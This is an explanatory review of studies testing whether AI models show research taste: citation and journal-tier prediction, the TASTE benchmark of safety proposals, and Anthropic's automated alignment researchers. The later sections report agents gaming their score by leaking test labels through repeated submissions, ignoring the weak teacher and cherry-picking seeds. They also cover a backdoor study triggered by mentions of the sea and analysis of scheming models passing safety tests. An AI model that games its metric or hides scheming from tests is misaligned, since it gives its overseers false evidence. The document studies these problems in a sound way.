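Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object to citations for other reasons. Citations take years to accumulate, depend on authors' networks and the journal's prestige, and don't yet exist when someone is deciding whether to pursue an idea. Gong and colleagues trained models on journal decisions instead.

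The management research experiment used 19 journals sorted into four tiers. Each paper was reduced to a short pitch that gave its question and theoretical framing but left out its methods, results, authors and journal. The models were trained on 4,479 examples to name the journal's tier from the pitch, then tested on 120 newer pitches, 30 from each tier.

| Judge | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0% |
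| Eleven leading models, average | 31.1% |
| Best of the eleven, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.8% |
| Journal editors and board members, individually | 36.2% |
| The same experts by majority vote, excluding ties | 41.6% |
| Model trained by reinforcement learning to reason first | 40.3% |
| Best model trained to name the tier directly | 59.2% |

The eleven leading models were poor at naming the tier of a management research pitch but much better at picking which of two pitches came from the higher tier. GPT-5.2 picked correctly 78.7% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 77.3%, compared with 84.3% for a version of GPT-4.1 trained on the journal data. The untrained models could order the pitches fairly well, but they misplaced the boundaries between tiers. Six of the eleven never chose the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in a single tier. For choosing what to read first, ordering ideas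 well matters more than naming their tiers.

Training also worked in seven other social sciences, where the best model in each field scored between 55.0% (public administration) and 85.5% (psychology). The trained models were also more accurate when they were more confident. Averaged over all eight fields, they correctly judged 94.6% of the tenth of pitches they were most confident about, so a field could let the model sort the pitches it is confident about and send the rest to people.

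The models may have learned to match pitches to journals, which is narrower than taste. Journals differ in their subjects and vocabulary, so a model could identify the journal a pitch would suit and give that journal's tier. Gong and colleagues reply that if superficial clues revealed the tier, untrained models would not be close to chance. But untrained models could be close to chance even if such clues exist, because they have not been trained on which clues go with which tier. A test on journals left out of the training data would be more convincing.

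Two other tests by Gong and colleagues show that the models' accuracy depended on the wording of the pitches and the age of the training papers. When the researchers shortened the pitches, accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.3% for the small model GPT-4.1-nano, but only from 55.0% to 49.2% for the larger GPT-4.1. A model trained on papers from 2015 to 2020 reached 46.7% accuracy, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on recent papers. The model trained on older papers predicted the top tier about 50% too often, apparently because journals had become more selective.

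Journal tiers are also an incomplete record of decisions. The data contain no rejected manuscripts, and a paper in a lower-tier journal may never have been submitted to a higher-tier one.

### How the choice of pairs changes the score

*TastyBench*, an early-stage research update, seems to contradict these results. It started with 200 papers from January to March 2024 with at least 20 citations each, and kept 38 about using reinforcement learning to improve language models' mathematics, coding and reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and some weaker models compared the papers' core ideas, with the results removed. The researchers turned the models' choices into a ranking and checked it against how fast each paper had gathered citations over 15 months.

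All the models did badly, even when they were told that only citation speed mattered. Longer summaries of the methods hardly helped. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could read the full introduction and methods sections, which often discuss results, its ranking reached a correlation of 0.525 with the real one.

Lack of training cannot explain the contrast, because GPT-5.4 got 81.6% on the main test of Tong and colleagues without any special training. The papers being compared are a more likely explanation. Suppose a judge's scores have a correlation of r with papers' true citation impact, and both follow normal curves. If two papers' impacts differ by d standard deviations, the judge orders them correctly with probability

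Φ(r × d/√(2(1 − r²))),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve below x. The table gives the results for a single judge with r = 0.5, whose accuracy on random pairs would be 67%.

| True difference between the papers (d) | Accuracy of the same judge |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 54% |
| 1 | 66% |
| 2 | 79% |
| 3 | 89% |

Tong and colleagues excluded pairs with similar citation counts from their main test. Their ICLR test was more extreme, because it paired papers from the top and bottom tenths of reviewers' ratings, with a median gap of 6.1 points on a 10-point scale. The judge's 88.5% on that test therefore doesn't mean it predicts reviewers' opinions better than it predicts citations.

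*TastyBench* did the reverse by choosing papers that were alike in topic, date and success. If the impact of those papers varied only 30% as much as in the wider field, the same judge's correlation would fall from 0.50 to 0.17. With 38 papers, the margin of error on a correlation is about 0.3 either way, so the test could easily miss a correlation that small.

People have the same difficulty. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) followed up papers submitted seven years earlier to NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference. Among the 414 accepted papers, reviewers' scores had almost no correlation with later citations (0.051). *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) reports a correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, and attributes the low figure for accepted papers to their restricted range.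 Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not good ones. *TastyBench* had no human comparison, and these results suggest that experts might also have done badly on its 38 papers. *TastyBench* is therefore good evidence that the models were not far better than people, but not that they were worse.

The figures are much higher when the range of papers is much wider. *ForeCite* (Hull and Bihlo, 2025) trained a model on part of a collection of more than 900,000 biomedical articles published over 25 years. The model's predicted citation rates had a rank correlation of 0.826 with the real ones. The model read full articles, including their results, so the range of papers is not the only reason for the high correlation. When a smaller model was tested on articles published after its training period, its correlation fell from 0.713 to 0.511 over about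 two years.

### What citations reward besides importance

A paper can collect citations for reasons that have little to do with importance. Matching pairs by subcategory and date removes some of these influences:

- Size of the topic: a paper can get more citations when more people work on its subject. Matching prevents comparisons between, say, a large branch of physics and a small branch of mathematics, but a subcategory such as machine learning still contains both crowded and nearly empty topics.
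- Fashion: two papers from the same month face the same fashions, but only one of them may be about a fashionable subject. Matching leaves this difference in place, and a judge can gain accuracy by learning it.
- Usefulness as a tool: researchers cite software, datasets and surveys because they are convenient. Matching does not remove this at all. Whether it should is debatable, since a tool that thousands of people use is significant in its own way.
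- Prestige: the judge doesn't see authors' names, but famous authors and laboratories still attract citations, and those citations still determine the labels.

McCoubrey, Salatino and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Encode Scientific Quality?*, give direct evidence about some of these influences. They used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret, and looked for features that separated the most cited quarter of computer science papers from the least cited quarter. Simple classifiers built on these features were right 65% to 72% of the time. In all three versions of the experiment, the classifiers used a feature for surveys and reviews, which tend to be cited more. Other useful features responded to the names of technologies, including popular ones such as cloud computing and big data. McCoubrey and colleagues link both kinds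 of feature to how easily other researchers find a paper.

Kale and colleagues removed about 32,000 surveys from their data because surveys mainly summarise earlier work. Tong and colleagues instead ran two stricter tests. One used 541 pairs in which both papers came from the same computer science professor, and the other used 245 pairs with similar titles and abstracts. Training still improved the two Qwen3 models by 8.3 to 11.8 points in both tests.

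The judge must therefore have learned more than which professors and broad topics are popular. But two papers by the same professor can still differ in co-authors, budgets and publicity. *TastyBench* raises the possibility that citation speed partly measures access to computing power, which an abstract may reveal. The stricter pairs were used only for testing, so the training labels still included every influence that the ordinary matching had left in. A generator trained on the judge's scores can learn to exploit any of these influences.

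### Citations as a community verdict

Tong and colleagues defend citations with an argument from the philosophy of art. David Hume held that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges, and Immanuel Kant described taste as a shared sense that takes account of how other people would judge. Tong and colleagues argue that a research community reaches such a verdict over time by reusing and extending some work more than other work, and that citations record that verdict.

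The argument has some force because reuse is evidence that a paper was useful to somebody. Counting reuse across a field also reduces the influence of any one person's blind spots, which a model of a single researcher's taste would copy. The judge's success with reviewers' scores also shows that citation counts match reviewers' judgments in many clear cases.

But researchers usually cite a paper without judging whether it is better than the alternatives. They may cite a dataset because their experiment used it, or a survey because it saves a paragraph of explanation. A paper may also go uncited because researchers never came across it. Hull and Bihlo give the example of Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computability, which they say went almost uncited for decades and would probably have been rejected by a system that selected papers by predicted citations. They also warn that authors could change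 their wording to raise a predicted score without improving the research. Citations come from other researchers, so they are a poor guide to what matters to patients or the public.

These objections are less serious if the judge only decides which finished papers a specialist should read first. They matter more when it chooses which untested ideas to pursue, because its training data contain only published papers. The judge can learn how much people use the results of successful projects, but those papers cover few failed projects. It could therefore favour a project whose results would be widely used, even when the chance of success is too small to justify the cost. It would need a separate estimate of how likely the project is to work, perhaps from a model trained to predict experimental results.

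## TASTE, a test of judgement about AI safety proposals

A project's success is easy to judge only if its goal can be measured. AI safety research, which tries to prevent AI systems from causing harm, often lacks such a measure. Some safety projects have a numerical target, and Claude agents have already carried out one, but many others concern the risks of models that nobody has built yet. Detecting deception is also hard to score, because researchers have to establish what a model believes and intends. A model that behaves honestly only because it has recognised the test gets the same score as an honest model. Trial and error is a poor way to decide whether a powerful model is safe to release, because a wrong answer could do irreversible harm.

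Without a score, researchers rely on each other's judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can predict that judgement. The benchmark, released in August, has 92 pairs of safety project proposals. A model is right about a pair if it picks the proposal that an experienced researcher preferred.

### How the researchers built the test

Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for the Anthropic Fellows Program, which runs four-month safety projects. Claude Opus 4.6 read each proposal and worked out questions that might have led to it. One question was how to anticipate attacks that a safety system's testers had never thought of. The team added some questions of its own and kept 45 in total.

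For each question, Claude drafted 80 proposals and a series of automated filters reduced them to three, leaving 135 in total. The filters favoured drafts that resembled the human proposals. Baig and colleagues thought this made Claude's proposals better but less novel.

Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, judged the proposals. Four of them worked on each question, in three steps:

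1. Each researcher scored the three proposals from 1 (a typical language-model idea) to 5 (an idea worthy of a full-time safety researcher), and rated their own confidence as weak, medium or strong.
2. The four split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements.
3. Each researcher revised their scores and confidence.

The schedule allowed about six minutes per proposal for individual reading and another four for discussion.

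Baig and colleagues then looked for pairs of proposals that one researcher, after discussion, had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence in both scores. That researcher's preference became the correct answer. This gave 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so the team limited each proposal to ten appearances. That left 92 pairs made from 50 proposals.

### What raised agreement

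Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher with the two who had worked on the same question in the other discussion pair, so a persuasive partner couldn't raise the figure.

Before discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Discussion alone did not improve agreement, which was 49% across all judgements afterwards. Confident judgements made before discussion agreed 59% of the time. Agreement clearly beat chance only for strongly confident judgements made after discussion, which matched the other pair's 68% of the time. Averaging partners' scores from before the discussion gave only 57% agreement, so talking did more than cancel out random errors.

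The table shows how agreement changed as the filters became stricter. Some pairs contain proposals for the same question, and others for different questions.

| Judgements included | Same question | Different questions |
|---|---|---|
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% | 54% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% | 64% |
| The same, with scores at least 2 points apart | 83% | 79% |
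| The final 92 pairs | 82% | 76% |

Overall agreement in the final set is 77%, but Baig and colleagues had to estimate it indirectly. When two proposals answered different questions, often no single researcher in the other discussion pairs had scored both, so the team took each proposal's score from whoever was available and treated the higher-scored proposal as preferred. This adds noise, because a strict researcher's 3 may mean the same as a generous researcher's 4.

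The more usual method, which counts only pairs in which one other researcher scored both proposals, gives 83%. It covers only 50 of the 92 pairs, so the figure may be higher partly because of which pairs remain. The 77% also depends on which pairs the team removed to meet the limit of ten. When the team removed pairs at random instead, agreement ranged from 70% to 82%.

Baig and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 classify 129 disagreements from transcripts of the discussions. In 32% of them, somebody had misread a proposal, found it confusing or not known about earlier work. More time and better writing could fix many of these. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. An experiment might settle these. But in 21%, the researchers weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently. Two people who fully understand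 a proposal can still disagree for that reason, and collecting labels more carefully won't produce an answer that is right for both.

### How the models scored

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. Each model saw every pair in both orders, with and without the original questions. The first column of results averages over all of these versions, while the other two cover only those that included the questions.

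| Judge | All 92 pairs | Different questions (74 pairs) | Same question (18 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60% | 69% | 31% |
| Kimi K3 | 59% | 66% | 33% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56% | 60% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 52% | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 49% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 47% | 22% |
| Other researchers | 77% | 76% | 82% |

With 92 pairs, each overall score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. The 19 models averaged 52%, and their scores varied about as much as random guessing would produce. The best of 19 independent random guessers would score about 60% on average, so Fable 5's overall score is weak evidence that it can do the task at all.

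Its 69% on pairs from different questions is better evidence, because chance alone would rarely produce a score that high on 74 pairs, but that score fell to 61% when the questions were hidden. Fable 5's overall score also rose with longer reasoning, from 48% at its lowest setting to 60% at its highest.

On pairs of proposals for the same question, 16 of the 19 models scored below 50% when they could see the question. Models with no skill would be about as likely to score above 50% as below it. The low-scoring models probably favoured proposals that answered the question well, although the instructions had told both researchers and models not to focus on that. Hiding the question raised the scores of five leading models by an average of 17 points. There are only 18 such pairs, but they resemble a common practical task, in which a laboratory must choose between several proposals for one problem.

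The models' novelty ratings also seem to have contained useful information that their choices didn't reflect. When five of the models rated which proposal in each pair was more novel, their ratings correlated with the researchers' preferences at 0.36 to 0.51. But their own choices were almost unrelated to those ratings and mostly followed their judgements of importance, which correlated with the researchers' preferences at only 0.07 to 0.23.

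Small changes to the test affected the results. In the main version, models had to predict what a particular researcher would prefer. When they were prompted to give their own judgement instead, Opus 5's score rose from 51% to 62%, while Fable 5's stayed at 60%. Baig and colleagues also removed every pair containing one of the four most common proposals, which left 52 pairs. On these, Fable 5 scored 62% and the other researchers about 70%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

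### Whether the researchers are right

The filters select pairs in which one confident person saw a clear difference, so the 77% describes fairly easy decisions. Like the citation judges, this judge would do worse on closer pairs. When researchers had weak or medium confidence, their agreement stayed near chance even after discussion. Nobody can build a useful test of expert preference from those judgements, because the experts share no preference to predict. A research programme still has to make such choices, and TASTE doesn't measure how well a model would make them.

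The filters did not require other researchers to agree with the label. In 16 of the 92 pairs, most of the comparisons with other researchers favoured the opposite proposal. A model that sided with those researchers would lose the point.

Suppose that each pair has a right answer, and that two researchers each find it with probability q and make mistakes independently. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

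agreement = q² + (1 − q)².

Agreement of 77% then implies that q is about 0.87. Even a perfect judge would match the labels only 87% of the time, because the other 13% of labels would be wrong. The 53% agreement before discussion implies that q is only 0.62.

The calculation does not hold if researchers share mistakes. People who trained in the same programmes and read the same papers may all overrate a fashionable method, which would raise agreement without making anyone more accurate. TASTE's ten researchers came from two organisations, and two of the researchers supplied 65 of the 92 labels. Nobody has carried out the proposals to see which were better, and in the Stanford studies, reviewers' scores for proposals were a poor predictor of which ones turned out better when carried out.

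A high score on TASTE would therefore show that a model could stand in for these researchers in giving quick feedback on proposals. It would be weaker evidence of good judgement, and a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose points whenever it correctly disagreed with them.

The researchers' blind trial of December 2025 also shows how little a quick review can establish. They entered two proposals written by an earlier AI generator in a real selection round for the Fellows Program. One ranked 37th out of 74 and the other ranked last, and nobody noticed that a model had written them. In another comparison, reviewers preferred AI-written and human-written proposals about equally often, but this could be noise because they agreed with each other only about half the time.

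### Readers' objections

One reader of the announcement objected that the researchers had discussed the proposals and the models had not. Human agreement beat chance only after discussion, so the reader doubted the conclusion that models are worse than human researchers. The TASTE team replied that letting a model reconsider during its reasoning time is a more principled way to give it extra effort than staging a discussion. But the team accepted that it would be more precise to compare the models with pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals. The objection is a good one, and it would be easy to run an experiment in which several models debate each pair of proposals.

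Another reader thought that neither side had enough resources. Ten minutes is a short time to judge a research proposal, and the models wrote fairly short chains of reasoning without searching the web. More time might raise both scores, or it might show that some of the confident labels were wrong.

A third complaint was that Anthropic could use the benchmark to improve its models' research judgement in general, which would speed up AI development as well as safety work. The team answered that developers will build tests of judgement for easily measured research anyway, and that skill on one hard-to-measure task does not seem to transfer very well to others, though it conceded that this may change in future. Because TASTE has only 92 pairs, its methods for collecting labels will probably have more influence than its data.

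### A bias towards approval

A test that has a judge choose between two proposals cannot show whether the judge is too lenient, because the judge has to prefer one even if both are bad. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had models judge proposals one at a time on whether the planned experiments could properly test the hypothesis, regardless of whether the idea was new or important.

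Ho and colleagues rebuilt 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to the ICLR conference, using a language model to extract each hypothesis and experimental plan without the results. They used the conference reviewers' soundness scores to label 641 proposals as sound and 458 as unsound. They left out papers with middling scores and those on which reviewers disagreed.

Under an ordinary prompt, twelve models approved 91.8% of the sound proposals on average, but also 74.0% of the unsound ones. Under a stricter prompt to reject any proposal that was not clearly strong, they approved only 19.9% of the unsound proposals, but also only 36.2% of the sound ones. GPT-5.4 was among the most balanced judges under the ordinary prompt, but rejected every proposal under the stricter one.

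Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 proposals, half of them unsound. With the ordinary prompt, the models would pass 459 sound and 370 unsound proposals. With the strict prompt, they would pass 181 sound and about 100 unsound ones. The models' accuracy, averaged across the two kinds of proposal, was 59% with the ordinary prompt and 58% with the strict one, so the new instructions mostly changed how often the models passed a proposal. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose average rose from 63% to 69%.

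The ICLR reviewers had read complete papers, so poor results may have influenced their scores. To check this, Ho and colleagues had twelve machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the plans alone. The models still approved 64.8% of the ones the researchers considered unsound. But only one researcher judged each proposal, so the data don't show how often a second would have agreed. In TASTE, first impressions from a single researcher were close to useless as labels, although soundness may be easier to agree on than overall quality.

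The models could recognise serious flaws. When Ho and colleagues replaced the experiments in 100 sound proposals with ones that clearly did not fit the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. A model like that could help catch obvious mistakes, but it would be a poor final judge of proposals.

### Predicting the rest of a safety paper

Another way to avoid collecting opinions is to treat a good published paper as the answer. A test from July 2026 used four AI safety papers. Claude Opus 4.8 divided each paper into separate findings and hid all but the main one. Seven models then proposed up to 64 follow-up experiments each, and Opus 4.8 checked which hidden experiments the proposals matched. The table gives the average number matched over four runs, and the number that at least one eligible model matched.

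| Subject of the paper | Hidden experiments | Fable 5 | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Any model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model values from a written specification | 8 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 8 |
| Whether models notice text inserted into their own answers | 12 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 8.8 | 10 |
| Shaping a model's alignment in early training | 9 | 4.5 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 7 |
| Misbehaviour that appears only after a certain cue | 7 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2 |

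Scores depended more on the paper than on the model, and Fable 5 did no better than the smaller Sonnet 4.6. In the last paper, researchers trained a model on harmless recipes mixed with poisonous fish recipes, and it then gave harmful answers when a prompt mentioned the sea. Five of the hidden experiments linked this to inoculation prompting, a connection missing from every model's response. In inoculation prompting, researchers openly request bad behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to adopt it generally.

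One model suggested making the fish recipes harmless and the others poisonous, to see whether the effect depended on fish. This was a sensible experiment, but it received no credit because the paper's authors had not run it. The test measures how well models predict the choices of one group of researchers, so a low score can mean either that the group was unusually imaginative or that several other plans were just as good.

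The test's creators also reported that Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 had memorised the paper on early training, so they left both out of the last column. A critic pointed out that Haiku 4.5 came out in October 2025, two months before the paper. The creators acknowledged using the wrong dates. Their check had only asked models whether they recognised the text, and the weaker models may have falsely said yes. In a new check, no model could name any of that paper's authors. The critic suggested instead asking what a model remembers of a paper's contents, but doubted that any of the four papers had been memorised. The mistake therefore has little effect on the main results. The critic was more concerned about the small number of papers and whether the prompts had brought out the models' full ability.

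### Choosing what to do next

Models do better when a project has a fixed goal and quick results. *TasteVal* (2026) gave models eight AI research problems and measured how well they designed experiments and learned from the outcomes. Given 40 hours on a graphics processor, Claude Opus 5.5 beat a baseline set by 24 experts. But the problems were easy to score, and nobody tested whether the model could choose a good problem.

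Anthropic's comparison of next steps falls between these tests and TASTE. The sessions were open-ended investigations, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. Claude's best result, 64%, came from moments when the researcher was about to take a detour. Anthropic also examined 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of those comparisons. This makes it less likely that the judging Claude favours other Claudes.

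Neither percentage is an overall success rate. If all decisions were of these two kinds, with the same win rates, over two-thirds of researchers' decisions would have to be detours for Claude's suggestions to win more than half the time. The results suggest that Claude is useful for a second opinion when an investigation is going badly, but they do not support letting it overrule researchers by default.

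These results are compatible with the low scores on TASTE. A researcher who investigates a crash soon learns whether a step helped, and the judging Claude could see how the session ended. In TASTE, however, the researchers had no outcome to consult, and the models had to predict those researchers' opinions about whole projects.

Carrying out every proposal avoids the need to predict opinions, at least for small experiments. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six recent models propose and rank experiments based on seven new papers about language processing. Other AI agents then attempted all 415 experiments, and three models judged the results. The judges considered 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. The proposing models' top-ranked experiments matched the judges' favourites more often than random picks would have, but Kanke found no evidence that they were better than the experiments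 each model had written down first. The judges were also language models, so people might have valued the results differently.

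## Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

When a safety problem has a numerical target, AI agents can try hundreds of ideas and keep the ones that score best, so nobody has to guess in advance which will work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an April experiment of this kind. The agents studied how people could supervise a model more capable than themselves, which is part of alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend.

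### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

In the experiment, a small model stood in for human supervisors and a larger one for the model they would have to supervise. The small model, or teacher, labels training examples and gets some of them wrong. The larger model, or student, is trained on these labels, and researchers hope its existing capabilities will help it do better than its teacher.

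The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score)/(score of a student trained on correct labels − teacher's score).

If the teacher scores 60%, a student trained on correct labels scores 80%, and a student trained on the teacher's labels scores 75%, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues give the full account in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. The main task was to pick the better of two chatbot answers. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. Then nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem for five days and reached 0.97, for a total of about $18,000. The agents proposed methods, wrote the code, trained models and shared their findings on a forum. A separate server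 held the correct test labels and returned a PGR whenever an agent submitted predictions.

The comparison favours the agents because the two people only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and worked for many more hours. The agents could also submit as often as they liked and so used the test data to choose their methods, which probably makes 0.97 an overestimate.

Some of the winning ideas were simple. One, with a PGR of 0.68, trained the student first on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, then more gently on all of them. Another, with a PGR of 0.93, searched the student's internal activity for a pattern that behaved like a judgement of what was true. It gave more weight to examples where this pattern agreed with the teacher, then adjusted the student until its answers were confident and did not depend on the order of the options. Wen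 and colleagues say agents succeeded in many directions the researchers had expected to fail.

### Which ideas transferred

The researchers applied two of the best methods to new tasks, checking mathematical answers and code. They allowed changes to the settings but not to the methods. The best method reached 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, which was still double the human baseline. The second reached 0.75 in mathematics but made the results worse in coding. It relied heavily on the student's initial judgements, which were much weaker for code.

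They also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by half a point, which could have been due to chance. Anthropic calls the method the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues report that its PGR was 0.78, well below the best. The trial therefore did not test whether the best method works at that scale. Wen and colleagues suspect they had not drawn out enough of what the larger model knew. They also conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features specific to the data and models on which the agents found them.

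### How the agents exploited the score

The agents found several ways to raise the PGR without solving the problem:

- In mathematics, the most common answer to a question was usually right, so an agent told the student to pick it and ignore the teacher.
- In coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. They also grouped the programs by which model had probably written them and worked out which groups were usually correct.
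- Agents trained many copies of a model that differed only in their random starting numbers, kept the copy with the best score, and used it to train the next generation.
- An agent could change one answer, resubmit and see whether the PGR rose. If it did, the new answer was right. With 1,000 yes-or-no questions, about 1,000 submissions would reveal every label. The agents did this for the five examples they were least sure of.

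None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as strict as about ten in hundreds of hours of work. Some shortcuts in mathematics and coding also worked on test questions from a different source or difficulty level, so testing on such questions did not expose them. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught. To do this, they had to recognise that a method provides no evidence about supervision if it ignores the teacher, however high its score.

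### The choices people made

People decided much more in the experiment than which research directions to propose, though Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes proposing directions as their only meaningful role.

| Choice | What people decided |
|---|---|
| Question | How to train a strong model with a weaker model's supervision, which they considered unusually well suited to automation |
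| Metric | PGR, which came from a 2023 paper |
| Models | A pair with a large gap in ability, a teacher that beat chance, and training runs of less than two hours |
| Data | Three yes-or-no tasks, with the chat task for the main search because it was the hardest to game |
| Human baseline | Four earlier methods, which two researchers tuned |
| Starting directions | A different and deliberately vague one for each agent, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data |
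| Working method | No fixed sequence of steps, because imposing one had made the agents less effective |
| Valid results | Which shortcuts disqualified an entry |
| Follow-up | Which ideas to test on new tasks and on Claude Sonnet 4 |

The starting directions helped. Without them, the agents quickly settled on a few similar approaches, although they still reached almost three times the human baseline. Progress was much slower when the researchers gave more detailed guidance by having Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, partly because many ideas that sounded principled did not work. This fits the Stanford finding that attractive AI proposals often disappoint when carried out.

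Anthropic suggests that a large volume of ideas might make up for a lack of research taste. That seems right for choosing methods within this experiment, since the agents could easily test an idea instead of relying on a good guess. But they had no score for whether raising the PGR was worth doing, a question the researchers had already answered when they chose the problem.

### Ten known failures

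In August 2026 a second study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), gave the agents problems closer to everyday safety work. It covered ten kinds of bad behaviour: sycophancy, compliance with jailbreaks, prompt injection (following instructions hidden in data), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success) and concealing uncertainty. For each, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a training method that reduced it in a small open model. Each method trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

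The agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. On each, the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves is

(new score − original score)/(1 − original score),

where 1 is a perfect score. A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 therefore counts as 0.5. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, and it is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method with shares of 0.8, 0.7 and 0 scores nothing, although its ordinary average is 0.5. An agent could not make up for ignoring one benchmark by doing well on another.

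For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Methods the researchers selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in nearly all cases they reduced bad behaviour in conversations with an AI auditor that invented its own scenarios. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, so the researchers' choice of several different benchmarks helped determine whether the agents found a real fix.

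### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and could not revise an idea after seeing its results. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

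The agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods, compared with about four human ideas per failure. Even if all the ideas came from the same normal distribution, the best of 150 would beat the best of four by about 1.6 standard deviations on average. The agents could also learn from earlier attempts. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, and say that researchers at leading AI companies might have produced stronger ideas with more time and better incentives. The study does show that agents can search through methods cheaply, since an agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers paid participants $150 an hour.

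Chen and colleagues next compared 30 runs that started from the human ideas with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either. These agents may not need a specialist to suggest a method, but they still drew on human ideas, because every run began with a survey of published research. In sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods followed an approach based on a 2023 paper. In a test with one run per condition, removing the survey reduced the score from 29.4% to 20.7%.

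A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. None of the 39 was among the methods the researchers reported. The monitor ran on the same model as the agents, so it may have missed tricks that this model tends to overlook.

The tests for side effects were also fairly weak. The researchers rejected a method only if it clearly damaged mathematics, general knowledge or instruction-following. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, but even these drops were within the margin of error. Other abilities could have suffered without anyone noticing. Nobody tested whether the improvements survived extensive further training.

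In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It raised the audit score to 65%, close to the released model's 72%, with only about 2,400 examples. However, the agent had optimised the same ten kinds of behaviour that the audit measured.

This work depends on people having already described and measured a failure. The title of the blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, leaves out the important restriction "well-characterized". The researchers used only models that showed each problem often enough to measure. If a new or rare failure has no benchmark, the agents have no score to improve.

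### Errors in results and errors of significance

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents does the research needed to show that the next is safe. The plan's final product is an estimate of the probability that the new model is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. Bowkis and colleagues argued in May that this estimate could be badly wrong even if no agent tries to sabotage the research.

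A safety estimate can be wrong because a result is false, as when leaked labels inflate a PGR. It can also be wrong because people misjudge what a true result implies about safety, which is an error of significance.

The weak-to-strong method with a PGR of 0.93 shows how this could happen. It rewards the student for giving confident answers that do not change when the options swap places. A deceptive future model could still give its supervisors false answers confidently and consistently. Even if every number in the study were right and other researchers got exactly the same score, it would be a mistake to take that score as evidence that the method would control such a model.

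A similar mistake can arise when people combine several studies. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a model is safe but share an unnoticed assumption. To put invented numbers on this, suppose there is a 50% chance that a model is scheming. A test always passes a safe model, but passes a scheming one only half of the time. After ten independent passes, the chance of scheming is 1/1,025, or about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten tests rely on the same false assumption and would pass any model. The chance of scheming after ten passes is then

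(0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1)/(1 + 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1) = 9.2%.

For one test, the shared assumption raises the risk only from 33% to 35%, so a reviewer who checked the papers one at a time would find each nearly as convincing as it looked. But over ten papers, the true risk is about 90 times the estimate, and more tests of the same kind could never bring it below 9%.

The most important study may also be missing. Bowkis and colleagues list steering a body of research as another task that people find hard to supervise, because it requires judging which directions are worth pursuing and whether the work as a whole is broad enough. A programme could complete a thousand sound studies of measurable failures and never examine the failure that will matter, and checking those studies more carefully would not reveal the gap. An agent could make the evidence easier to combine by selecting a few key papers, but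 people would then have to trust its judgement about which papers were important.

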